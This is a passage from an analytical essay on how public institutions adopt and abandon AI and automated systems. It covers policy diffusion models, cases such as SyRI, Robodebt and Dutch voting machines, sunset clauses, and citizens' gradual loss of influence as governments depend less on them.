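X stands for the state's own traits: the health of its finances, personal income, the share of people in fundamentalist churches, and the time until the next election for governor. N is the number of neighbouring states that already had a lottery. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Berry and Berry estimated c at about 0.25, so each neighbour with a lottery made adoption more likely.

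How much more likely depended on conditions at home, because Φ is very flat when the probability is close to zero. Berry and Berry calculated these yearly chances for a state with average income and church membership:

| Neighbours with a lottery | Year after an election, average finances | Election year, poor finances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 30.0% |

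If AI spreads in the same way, an office with a comfortable budget might ignore its neighbours for years and then follow them as soon as money runs short.

The coefficient c doesn't explain why neighbours matter. A state might adopt a lottery because it had learned that lotteries work, but also to stop people near the border from spending their money on tickets in the next state. According to notes on *A formal model of learning and policy diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter make the more basic objection that the usual methods can't distinguish between states that learn from one another and states that each experiment alone. This matters a good deal for AI because when a company releases a much better model, a hundred offices may adopt it in the same month without having influenced each other.

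Berry and Berry drop a state from their data in the year after it adopts a lottery, since it can't adopt again, so the data also can't show whether the state later closed its lottery. Shipan and Volden treat their cities the same way.

An equation for abandonment needs the opposite sample, made up only of institutions that already have the system:

P(abandon) = Φ(a′ + b′X + c′M + dF − kE)

Here M is the number of similar institutions that have dropped the system, F is the number in which it has visibly failed, and E is the exit cost. If c′ is above zero, exits spread. If d is above zero, institutions learn from failures elsewhere, whether or not the failing institutions dropped the system. The last term can weaken both effects. Adoption elsewhere can raise E, as with the ten offices that shared caseworkers, so it may make an office both more likely to adopt and less likely to leave.

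Small differences in the abandonment rate have large effects over time. Suppose that each year 20% of the offices without AI adopt it and 5% of those with it abandon it. Out of 100 offices, the number with AI settles at 80, because each year four of the other 20 adopt it and four of the 80 abandon it. If leaving becomes harder and the abandonment rate falls to 1%, the number settles at about 95, leaving about five offices without AI instead of 20.

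### Whether failures spread

The most direct evidence on abandonment comes from American welfare policy. After a 1996 reform, states tried various rules for moving people from welfare into work. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, compared all 50 states in pairs from 1997 to 2002. For pairs in which both states had the same policy, Volden examined what one did when the policy failed in the other. A policy counted as failing if it did badly at getting recipients into jobs, reducing the welfare rolls or reducing poverty.

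States were much more likely to abandon a policy that had failed in another state. They learned more when the other state had a similar ideology and when their own legislature was more professional. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a summary from Volden's university, reports that states more than 70 points apart on an ideology scale were far less likely to learn from each other. Conservative states, for instance, did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states. Volden says in the summary that states learn from failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures", meaning those that pay members almost $100,000 a year. States that pay legislators less than $10,000 did not learn from others' failures.

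In the equation above, this is evidence that d is positive. It isn't evidence that c′ is positive, because Volden tested how states responded to another state's failure, and a state could fail without abandoning anything. The welfare states also had two advantages over an office with a failing AI system. They had common measures of failure, such as how many recipients found work, whereas benefits offices may not publish comparable figures on wrongful refusals. And a state that drops a rule about job training doesn't have to restore old software or retrain people in lost skills. The result therefore shows that institutions can learn from failure when they can see it and have the means to act on it. A small benefits office probably resembles the low-paid legislatures, since nobody there has the job of studying other offices.

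Little research besides Volden's examines whether abandonment spreads. Shipan and Volden called the literature on diffusion vast in 2008, and researchers have since collected the adoption dates of more than 700 state laws in a single database. Volden could cite work on how governments close agencies and remove dams, but wrote that little was known about whether they abandon policies that have failed elsewhere. Gilardi (2016) calls adoption a natural focus for diffusion research and cites only Volden to show that abandonment can be studied too. There is too little research to conclude that exits rarely spread, but anyone who expects one office's withdrawal from AI to set off others also has very little evidence for it.

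### How AI and its rules have spread

An AI model can spread quickly between institutions, as DeepSeek's did among China's local governments. The company released its R1 model in January 2025. In February, the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou urged senior city officials to master models like DeepSeek's and use them in decisions, according to *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (The Star, 2025). Guangzhou put DeepSeek's open-source model on its government network, China Daily reported. By late March, at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025).

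Two months is too short for many cities to have learned from each other's results. They were more likely copying one another, following signals from higher authorities, or responding separately to the same good, free product. Thome adds that the technology was at first limited to customer and business services, so most of these cities could probably have stopped using it without much trouble.

In the United States, rules about AI have spread through shared documents. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared the guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico have given schools. Of the 5,351 references they traced in 1,539 pages, only 61 were to other states, mostly a few early movers such as Oregon and Washington. But 78% of the documents cited TeachAI, a non-profit, and some reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. The documents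 seem to resemble each other mainly because the states used the same outside source.

Memon and colleagues also tested whether a state's priorities matched its circumstances, such as its rural population, broadband access, school spending or politics. They found no relationship, which is consistent with copying, but the test was weak. It covered only 36 documents, and almost all of them addressed the same main topics, with data privacy and academic integrity each appearing in 97%. That left little variation for a state's circumstances to explain. A better reason for concern is that fewer than half of the states committed to reviewing their guidance regularly, so many could keep a mistake from a widely used template for years.

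Local governments, too, have largely built their AI policies from the language of other governments and organisations, according to researchers cited in Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025). One source is the GovAI Coalition, which San José founded in November 2023. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies. Members have written policies from its templates and submitted more than 100 contracts for cooperative purchasing, in which agencies buy on terms another agency has already negotiated.

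Shared contracts can lead many agencies to the same supplier, but shared templates could also make it easier to leave. If a template required every supplier to return the agency's data and every agency to practise working without the system, hundreds of agencies might adopt those protections, including small towns whose own lawyers might never have written them. But the templates reach only some governments. Coates' Canons' *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026) notes that many US local governments still have no AI policy.

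AI also spreads from one employee to another without any decision by the institution. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of public employees in the UK, 32% in the US and 19% in the European Union said their organisation had adopted AI. Individual use was higher everywhere. In European education, 86% of respondents used AI, but only 22% said their organisation had adopted it.

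An institution can't formally abandon a tool that it never adopted. If a manager blocks a chatbot on office computers, staff may use it on their phones. But an employee who drafts letters with a personal chatbot account usually hasn't changed the office's templates and procedures, so the employee can go back to using them as long as they still know how to write the letters.

### Ties that don't depend on copying

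In the cases described so far, one institution has affected another by setting an example, competing with it or giving it an order. Institutions can also become linked because they share systems or serve the same public, even if none of them pays attention to what the others choose.

Shared platforms are the most obvious tie between institutions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) tell counties that, in principle, they should use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Provinces are to set up unified platforms, so that many jurisdictions can reuse a system one of them has built. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and more than 2,800 counties and districts. If each province ran one set of models, a county that compared its results with thousands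 of others would see at most 31 different arrangements.

Centralisation of this kind removes a county's freedom to switch supplier, but it makes switching easier for the province, which can replace a model for everyone at once. The guidelines also call for a unified ledger of models and computing resources, so a province should know what it would be replacing. The province can also turn off the platform in a day, but returning to human work requires every county to have its own people ready to take over, and a county that prepared early would gain nothing from it until the platform was turned off.

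Common data standards can help or hinder an exit, depending on who can meet them. Suppose the payments agency requires each claim to include a standard set of fields. If the fields are things like income and date of birth, a caseworker or any supplier's system can fill them in, so a benefits office can replace or drop its AI without the payments agency noticing. But if the standard includes a risk score that only a model can calculate, an office working by hand can't submit a complete claim. Letting offices mark such a field "decided by a person" would allow them to keep processing claims by hand, at almost no cost.

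The public's use of AI can also make it harder for an institution to give up its own. People and firms now use AI to write applications, assemble evidence and draft appeals, and they will continue whatever the institution does. Suppose an office once needed 40 caseworkers to decide 400 claims a day by hand. If AI makes it easier to apply and claims rise by a quarter, it needs 50. If longer letters also make each claim take 20% more time to decide, it needs 60. An office that kept all 40 caseworkers would still be a third short of the staff it needed to decide claims by hand again.

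These percentages are invented, and AI might also save offices time by helping claimants send complete forms. But a rise in workload would also affect offices that never adopted AI. They would have to hire, let their backlogs grow or automate, and some would probably automate because of the workload, without envying or copying other offices. The extra work would also limit what offices could achieve by abandoning AI together, since claimants would keep using their own.

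### When half-hearted adoption lasts

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that institutions end up fully dependent on AI once it starts to spread. Ercole models doctors who can adopt a tool fully, adopt it partly or reject it. The main example is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor who adopts it partly saves some typing and otherwise works as before. A doctor who adopts it fully also changes appointments and clinic routines to see more patients, which is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do the same.

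Suppose partial adoption gives a doctor a benefit of 3 points and a drawback of 1, for a net gain of 2. Full adoption gives a direct benefit of only 1 point and causes disruption that takes away 4, but it brings another 8 once enough of the clinic has changed. A doctor who changes alone loses 3 points, while one who changes along with everybody else gains 5. Each doctor does best by doing what most of the others do, so the clinic can settle into either partial or full adoption. Doctors in the model copy whatever seems to work for their colleagues, so a clinic that starts with few full adopters drifts to partial adoption and stays there.

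Ercole calls this a trap because the health service loses the larger gains. But it suits an institution that wants to be able to back out fairly well, because the booking system and staff routines haven't changed. A clinic that lost its note-taking software would go back to typing. To escape the trap, Ercole recommends measures such as having whole teams adopt together and deciding in advance how the gains will be shared. These would probably also make AI harder to give up.

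Partial adoption is still a step away from the old way of working. No doctor in the model keeps rejecting the tool, because any of them can gain 2 points by using it a little. Once enough doctors have changed their routines in an attempt at full adoption, the disruption cost starts to fall. It doesn't rise again even if the attempt fails and they slip back, because the clinic has begun to forget its old workflows. That makes the next attempt easier, unless the doctors have meanwhile lost trust in how managers share the gains. The same forgetting presumably makes it harder to return to work without AI, but the model doesn't include that effect.

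Ercole hasn't fitted this theoretical model to data. It also assumes that full adoption requires people to reorganise their work, which better AI may change. If an agent could rearrange the appointments itself, so that a doctor gained 3 points from full adoption without waiting for colleagues, partial adoption would no longer be stable. So partial adoption may protect an institution for a while, but relying on it to last through several more generations of AI would be risky.

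### How much variety is enough

Institutions can learn from each other only if they do things differently, and governments use AI in many different ways. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) compared 30 deployments and found that the same kinds of technology did different jobs at different levels of government. Federal agencies used AI for border control, taxation and defence, while cities mostly used it to run services.

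Most of that variety doesn't help with the question a benefits office needs to answer. A city that improves its road repairs with AI provides no evidence about AI that decides benefit claims. The office needs to compare itself with similar benefits offices that use a different system or none. Offices with different products may also be less different than they look, because the products may run on the same company's model and share its mistakes.

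A rough calculation shows how many offices without AI are enough to detect harm from it. Suppose AI raises the share of claims that an office wrongly refuses by one percentage point, and that offices also differ from each other by about a point for unrelated reasons. If 80 offices use AI and 20 don't, the unrelated differences would typically create a gap of about a quarter of a point between the two groups, so the extra point would stand out. If only five of the 100 offices don't use AI, the typical gap is nearly half a point, and the harm is still barely detectable. If only one doesn't, the typical gap is a full point, and nobody could distinguish the effect of AI from that office's peculiarities.

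Institutions can therefore keep learning from each other even after most offices have automated, as long as a few have not. The survey figures suggest that most public bodies are far from losing that ability. The danger is greatest for tasks where a ministry or a shared platform sets one arrangement for everyone, because a single decision can then eliminate the differences between offices. Governments could prevent that by keeping five or ten offices on a different system or on human work, and covering the extra cost.

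Other institutions would also need to hear about the results. Many governments now publish registers of the AI they use, but *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) points out that a policy can spread without becoming uniform, so registers may describe the same thing in ways that are hard to match. The American inventory doesn't record the reason for each exit or what replaced the system. If registers included this information in terms that other governments could search, an office in one country could find out that a product had failed in another before it signed a contract.

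## Public bodies that abandoned automated systems

Official registers seldom record why an agency dropped a system, so researchers have had to look for abandoned systems themselves. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest collection of government cases, with 61 automated systems that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The team asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and then studied 12 cases in detail, interviewing 23 people. Their definition covers any technical system that assists or replaces human decision-makers, so many of the 61 were simpler than what people now call AI. Just over half were in policing and justice, and 12 were used to detect fraud in welfare and benefits.

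Most exits had several causes. Redden and colleagues counted every factor that contributed to each decision, an average of 2.4 per system:

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
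| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The table makes the courts' role look larger than it was, because nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils, mostly on facial recognition. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded when the researchers finished.

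Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into regular use. Authorities dropped another 12 during development or after a trial, and the remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Only about half of the sample is therefore evidence about whether institutions can back out of systems they already use. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of these 31 exits, and an official review or legal challenge contributed to 18.

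In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) built timelines of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in companies and government, 24 of which had ended with the algorithm being abandoned. A campaign typically starts when somebody discovers that the system exists or does harm. Critics then gather evidence and publicise it, the owner responds, and the owner or a higher authority decides whether to repair the system or drop it. If they drop it, the owner still has to wind it down and deal with the people it harmed.

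The time it takes a public body to abandon an automated system varies widely. Oregon's human services department had spent four years using a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. Within two weeks, the department decided to stop using it. In Arkansas, disabled people fought for three years to end an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care. In Idaho, lawyers for people in a similar position spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement. All the exits that courts or regulators forced took much longer than the voluntary ones, partly because only public bodies that refuse to give up their systems end up in court.

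In a newer and larger count, *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that companies or public bodies had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases. But the researchers also asked practitioners about 17 systems that the practitioners had abandoned or thought their organisation should have abandoned, and ethical concerns featured in only three of those. Technical problems during development featured in 14, and shortages of money, staff or computing power in nine.

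The reasons researchers find for abandoning systems therefore depend heavily on whether they use a database of incidents, which collects scandals, or ask engineers, who remember projects that didn't work. One respondent's organisation had dropped a chatbot that helped people apply for public assistance, but might return to it when employees had more time.

### Six exits compared

The cases below show how much exits can differ in their causes, their speed and what they leave behind.

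| System | What ended it | How long it ran first | What people went back to | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands (fraud detection) | Court ruling, 2020 | More than 5 years | Other fraud checks | The loss of privacy |
| Robodebt, Australia (benefit debts) | Court case, 2019 | Nearly 4 years | Debts based on evidence of actual pay | Illness, lost homes and deaths |
| AI textbooks, South Korea | Errors and a change of government, 2025 | About 5 months | Paper textbooks | Spending by the state and publishers |
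| Voting machines, Netherlands | Security tests, 2006–2008 | More than 15 years | Paper ballots | Past votes that nobody can recount |
| Voting machines, Ireland | Expert commission, 2004 | Trials only | Paper ballots | More than €50 million |
| Voting machines, Germany | Constitutional court, 2009 | About 10 years | Paper ballots | Past votes that nobody can recount |

System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from many Dutch government agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state had not revealed how SyRI worked, so nobody could verify whether its algorithm discriminated. In 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government soon announced that it would not appeal, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection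 and the Dutch SyRI judgment*.

Johnson and colleagues say the SyRI ruling was about false accusations against thousands of people, and mention payments of €30,000 to families. Those details belong to a separate affair, in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. The difference matters for judging how hard it is to back out, because SyRI only suggested whom to investigate, so officials could switch it off without delaying any payments.

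The Netherlands gave up SyRI but still pools data to look for wrongdoing. A law that took effect in March 2025 lets four existing partnerships share data, under strict conditions, to fight organised crime and money laundering and to deal with complex care and safety problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Campaigners had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI", although its purposes differ from SyRI's. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority told the tax administration to replace two digital systems immediately and adjust four others. The authority had begun investigating after several systems turned out to resemble risk models it had already banned, according to MLex's *Dutch tax department must replace troublesome digital systems, data watchdog says* (2025).

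Suppliers can also bring a system back. One month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crime would happen, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

Robodebt used much simpler technology than SyRI but did far more damage. From 2016, the Australian government compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, often spreading the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had truthfully reported no income. The system then issued a demand for repayment, and the recipient had to prove that the debt was wrong.

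The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. It later agreed to refund more than A$700 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023, too late to have caused the exit. It explained why the exit took so long: officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method would be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

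Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. Australia did not need roughly 50 times as many staff to abandon it, because it could stop making most of the demands. Michigan could do the same with MiDAS, which had wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. In 2017 the state legislature required people to make fraud assessments again, according to Redden and colleagues. A benefits office that uses AI to decide claims cannot reduce its workload this way, because it must decide every claim with or without the system.

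South Korea acted fastest. Its schools began using AI textbooks in March 2025, for subjects including mathematics and English. In August the National Assembly stripped them of their status as official textbooks, which left each school free to choose, and the number of schools using them fell from roughly 4,100 to 2,100. *Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, attributes the reversal to factual errors and risks to pupils' data. Politics also mattered, because the textbooks were the previous president's project and the party that won the June election had opposed them. Korea had planned to use paper and AI textbooks side by side for several years, so teachers who gave up the AI version still had the paper one.

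### Why countries could go back to paper ballots

The Netherlands had the most to reverse, because almost all Dutch voters used voting machines by 2006 and many towns had done so since the 1990s. That October, campaigners showed on television that somebody with a few minutes' access to a common model could change its software and falsify the count. Later that month the government banned another maker's machines, about a tenth of the total, because their radio signals could reveal how people voted. Amsterdam had only three weeks before a national election but managed to hold it on paper. The government withdrew approval from the remaining machines in 2007, and the whole country has voted with pencil and paper since.

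Ireland abandoned electronic voting before adopting it nationwide. It tried voting machines in a few constituencies in 2002 and bought about 7,500 for use across the country in June 2004. Six weeks before the vote, an expert commission reported that it could not vouch for the machines' secrecy and accuracy, and the government postponed the plan. It kept the machines in storage for another five years before giving up on them. In 2012 it sold them for scrap for about €70,000, little more than 0.1% of what they had cost.

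In Germany, about two million people voted by machine in the 2005 federal election. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which these machines did not allow. It let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had made mistakes. Few AI systems could pass the court's test, but the test applies to elections, not to government decisions in general.

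Going back to paper was easy for reasons that seldom apply elsewhere. Marking a ballot takes no practice, and people can learn to count ballots in an evening. Election offices already recruit and train temporary staff for every vote. Many also still handled paper, because some towns had never automated or because citizens voted by post. Each election starts afresh, so nobody had to move old records out of the machines. Officials know the date of most elections well in advance, so they can prepare for months without work piling up.

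A benefits office has few of these advantages. Its caseworkers take years to become experts, its records are in the system it wants to leave, and another 400 claims arrive every day. The voting cases are good evidence that a whole country can reverse automation after more than a decade, but weak evidence that it could do so for skilled work that never pauses.

When the pandemic stopped exams in Britain in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers proposed. After protests, the exam boards replaced the adjusted grades with ones based on the teachers' assessments. They could correct every grade within days because they had kept those assessments. A benefits office would have a similar record to fall back on if its caseworkers recorded their own view before seeing the AI's answer.

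Such corrections are rare. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, owners did not revisit decisions they had made with the abandoned system. Employers didn't rescreen applicants they had rejected, for example. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can keep influencing behaviour and decisions, and proposes a protocol for tracing and reviewing what it leaves behind. If a benefits office had marked some claimants as high-risk and shared the marks with other departments, it would have to ask each department to delete them.

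### Criticised and kept

If abandoning a system depends on outside pressure and a workable alternative, systems that survive criticism should lack one or the other. Jordan's Takaful programme fits this fairly well. The government uses an algorithm to decide which poor families receive cash. It was still in use in 2024 despite years of criticism, and no court had forced officials to replace it. Officials refuse to release the full set of indicators it uses to measure poverty, so outsiders can't easily test it. The programme also can't help everyone who applies, so officials would need another way to choose recipients if they turned the algorithm off.

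Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again, and the estimate affects how much protection she gets. An independent audit criticised the system in 2022, and critics say it has underestimated the danger to some women, with terrible results. Spain has revised VioGén and kept it. On the pattern above, Spain might have dropped it, because the system had drawn plenty of press attention and there were police officers who had once judged the risk themselves.

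One possible reason is that officers now rely on the score. Régis and colleagues report that police followed it in 95% of cases, which could mean that the score is usually right or that officers have stopped forming their own view. Another reason is that critics mostly wanted better protection for women, and going back to unaided judgement might have protected them less. Repairing a flawed system can be the right choice when it may still be better than what came before.

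A court ruling forced Arkansas to abandon its care algorithm even though the state depended on it heavily. The state had no replacement ready, so officials scrambled to develop a new process, which included training people to assess beneficiaries. The state's dependence on the algorithm made the exit slow and messy.

### The exits and failures nobody sees

None of these studies can show how often institutions back out, because their samples leave out two large groups. One is systems that agencies drop quietly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired 72 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, according to MeriTalk. If those 72 were all among the 229 uses it had listed the year before, as the official definition of a retired use requires, the department gave up nearly a third of the 229 in a year. Researchers who search for protests and lawsuits would probably miss most of these cases.

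Britain's DWP did not announce that it had dropped its AI prototypes either. The Guardian found out through freedom of information requests, according to Tech Monitor, and two of the prototypes had appeared in the department's annual report as successes. Governments also close projects for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* describes a change of priorities.

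The other missing group consists of bad systems that institutions can't or won't cancel. Some never attract attention, and others are so deeply embedded that managers don't seriously consider dropping them. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, practitioners described five systems that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but didn't. In one case, a respondent had warned a client that the AI would invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

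The number of publicly cancelled systems doesn't show what share of bad systems agencies managed to remove. Suppose researchers find 60 public cancellations in each of two countries. In the first country, 100 systems deserved to end. Agencies quietly cancelled another 35, and five were too embedded to remove, so 95% of the bad systems went. In the second, 300 deserved to end. Agencies quietly cancelled another 20, and 220 are still running, so only 27% went.

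Overlooking systems that were dropped quietly makes backing out look slower and more painful than it usually is, but overlooking embedded systems makes it look more achievable. Nobody knows which error is larger. Less than 5% of the entries in Chappidi and Singh's database involved abandonment, but that doesn't answer the question, because the entries are controversies and many concern systems that needed only a repair or no change. Researchers could make a useful estimate by listing systems in operation, identifying those that failed an independent test, and following them for several years to see which ones their owners dropped.

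### Why institutions persist with failing systems

Organisations often put more money into a project after it starts to fail, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who divides research money between divisions of a company. Some students chose which division to fund and then learned that it had done badly. On average, they gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who learned that someone else had made the same bad choice gave it about $9 million. People seem to invest more partly to show that they were right the first time.

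Organizations are especially prone to persist with failing computer projects because an unfinished program always looks close to working. In a survey that Keil, Mann and Rai published in 2000, auditors of information systems indicated that 30% to 40% of such projects escalate to some degree. Public bodies have further reasons to persist, because cancelling a system attracts headlines about waste and a minister who continues can leave the problem to a successor. This seems to have happened in Ireland, which paid for five years to store voting machines that it never used again.

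Persistence isn't always a mistake. The American tax agency's rewrite of its old software ran late and over budget, but it eventually worked. Managers can rarely tell mid-project whether theirs will end like that one or like Ireland's. They can, however, write down in advance what results would make them stop, and let someone who did not choose the system judge whether those results have occurred. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did something like this when it tested burglary-prediction software. It commissioned an independent evaluation and decided after about four years not to continue.

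Institutions can also back out more easily when people can see an alternative working. Denver's new airport was supposed to open in 1993 with a fully automated baggage system, but the system mangled luggage in tests and repeatedly delayed the opening. In 1994 the city brought in an outside consultant and then paid for a conventional system with conveyors, carts and drivers. The airport opened the next year. United Airlines kept using a reduced version of the automated system until 2005, when it abandoned that too, expecting to save about $1 million a month in maintenance.

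### Laws that force a decision

A deadline can make managers decide whether to keep a system that they would otherwise leave running. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires American agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risks. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals in place for each high-impact use, or end that use.

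The deadline led agencies to withdraw some uses of AI. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to development, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The State Department retired one pilot use. But the Energy Department relabeled two uses as no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with one. The new labels may have been correct, but they also freed the agencies from having to meet the requirements for those uses. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update when the deadline passed.

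A sunset clause goes further by ending permission to use a system on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies could adopt such clauses when they introduce AI that makes decisions about people. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, recommends them for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The clause shifts the burden of persuasion from critics who want an institution to stop using a system to supporters who want it to continue.

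Experience outside AI suggests that legislators usually renew agencies and powers that are set to expire. Since 1977, Texas has had a sunset law that abolishes state agencies, typically after 12 years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. The legislature has kept about four in five of the agencies it reviewed, and moved the work of many of the others to another agency. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times, along with a related power from another law, before all three lapsed in 2020.

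The American evidence suggests that a sunset clause is more likely to lead to a review of an agency than to end it. A high renewal rate doesn't prove that these clauses fail, since most of the agencies may have deserved to continue, and Texas often changes how an agency works when it renews it. A review alone may be enough in some cases. The Dutch law on data partnerships has no expiry date among its published safeguards, but the minister promised a test of how it works after one year, as well as the usual review after five, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024).

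A sunset clause on an AI system that decides claims is also weak in practice if the office can't decide them any other way. Whoever votes on renewal then has to choose between a bad system and no benefits at all, and will renew. The clause works only if the office prepares for expiry as well as renewal. In the earlier example, an office with a core team of four needed two and a half years to train enough caseworkers to work by hand. Under a five-year clause, it would have to decide halfway through whether to leave. A better clause might require the office to show, well before the expiry date, that it could manage without the system.

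The European Union's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse a result, and can stop the system safely. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

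Some governments let people trigger an override. Régis and colleagues describe an "AI objection" in Schleswig-Holstein, which lets a person have an automated decision reset and reconsidered by a human. A steady flow of objections would also keep some caseworkers practised at making such decisions.

But an institution that can override individual decisions may still be unable to do without the system. The office that needs ten caseworkers with AI and 40 without it would need between 11 and 12 if staff redid 5% of the claims by hand, which it could probably afford. The office could therefore meet a duty to let people overrule the AI on any claim, yet have too few staff to do so on every claim at once.

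## Whether local exits would prevent gradual disempowerment

Even if every benefits office in a country could return to human work, citizens might still lose influence over their government. Votes, protests and courts give them some of that influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much also comes from the government's need for their work, taxes and cooperation, because nobody has ever lived under a government that could do without its people. Each office controls only its own staffing, so it can't decide how much the whole state needs its citizens.

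### Why governments need people

A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work, and if it needs willing soldiers, it also has a reason to give them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence did much to make states more responsive. Even a dictator needs enough people to staff the security forces, and officials and police officers can apply the law with some discretion or refuse an order they think is wrong.

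AI could reduce each of these needs. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending and £20 billion from AI companies. A general strike that halved what people pay would cost the government £40 billion. If AI companies later pay £80 billion and people £20 billion, the same strike would cost only £10 billion, so the government could more easily ignore it, though people would still have their votes.

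The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from resources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. Its government can largely avoid taxing people and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But oil doesn't determine a country's politics. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah, whose government relied largely on oil income. If AI had been running the oil fields, his government would have had less to fear from those workers. The precedent therefore supports the idea that a government's need for people matters, but no oil state is an example of what happens when that need almost disappears.

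Governments also have reasons to reduce their need for people. A country that falls behind its rivals in AI may lose economic and military power, and AI can handle cases around the clock for less than officials cost. An AI system that follows its instructions won't take bribes, build its own following or object on grounds of conscience. This appeals to a government that wants reliable staff, but officials' ability to object helps protect the public.

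The economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check. If AI took most jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for income when it no longer needed their taxes. Rules against manipulative AI-made media could likewise protect people while giving the government more control over what they read about it. Companies can also use their money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

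These examples show that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. They don't show that harm is inevitable, because one area can also improve another. Voters can elect a government that restrains companies, and a free press can expose a government that favours companies.

### From costly to irreversible

A change is hard but possible to reverse when someone has both the power and a reason to reverse it, but doing so would take a lot of money or work. It becomes effectively irreversible when nobody has both the power and a reason, even if reversing it would take the same amount of money or work. For example, a government could afford to retrain every caseworker in the country but never do it, because the people who wanted caseworkers back could no longer make it act.

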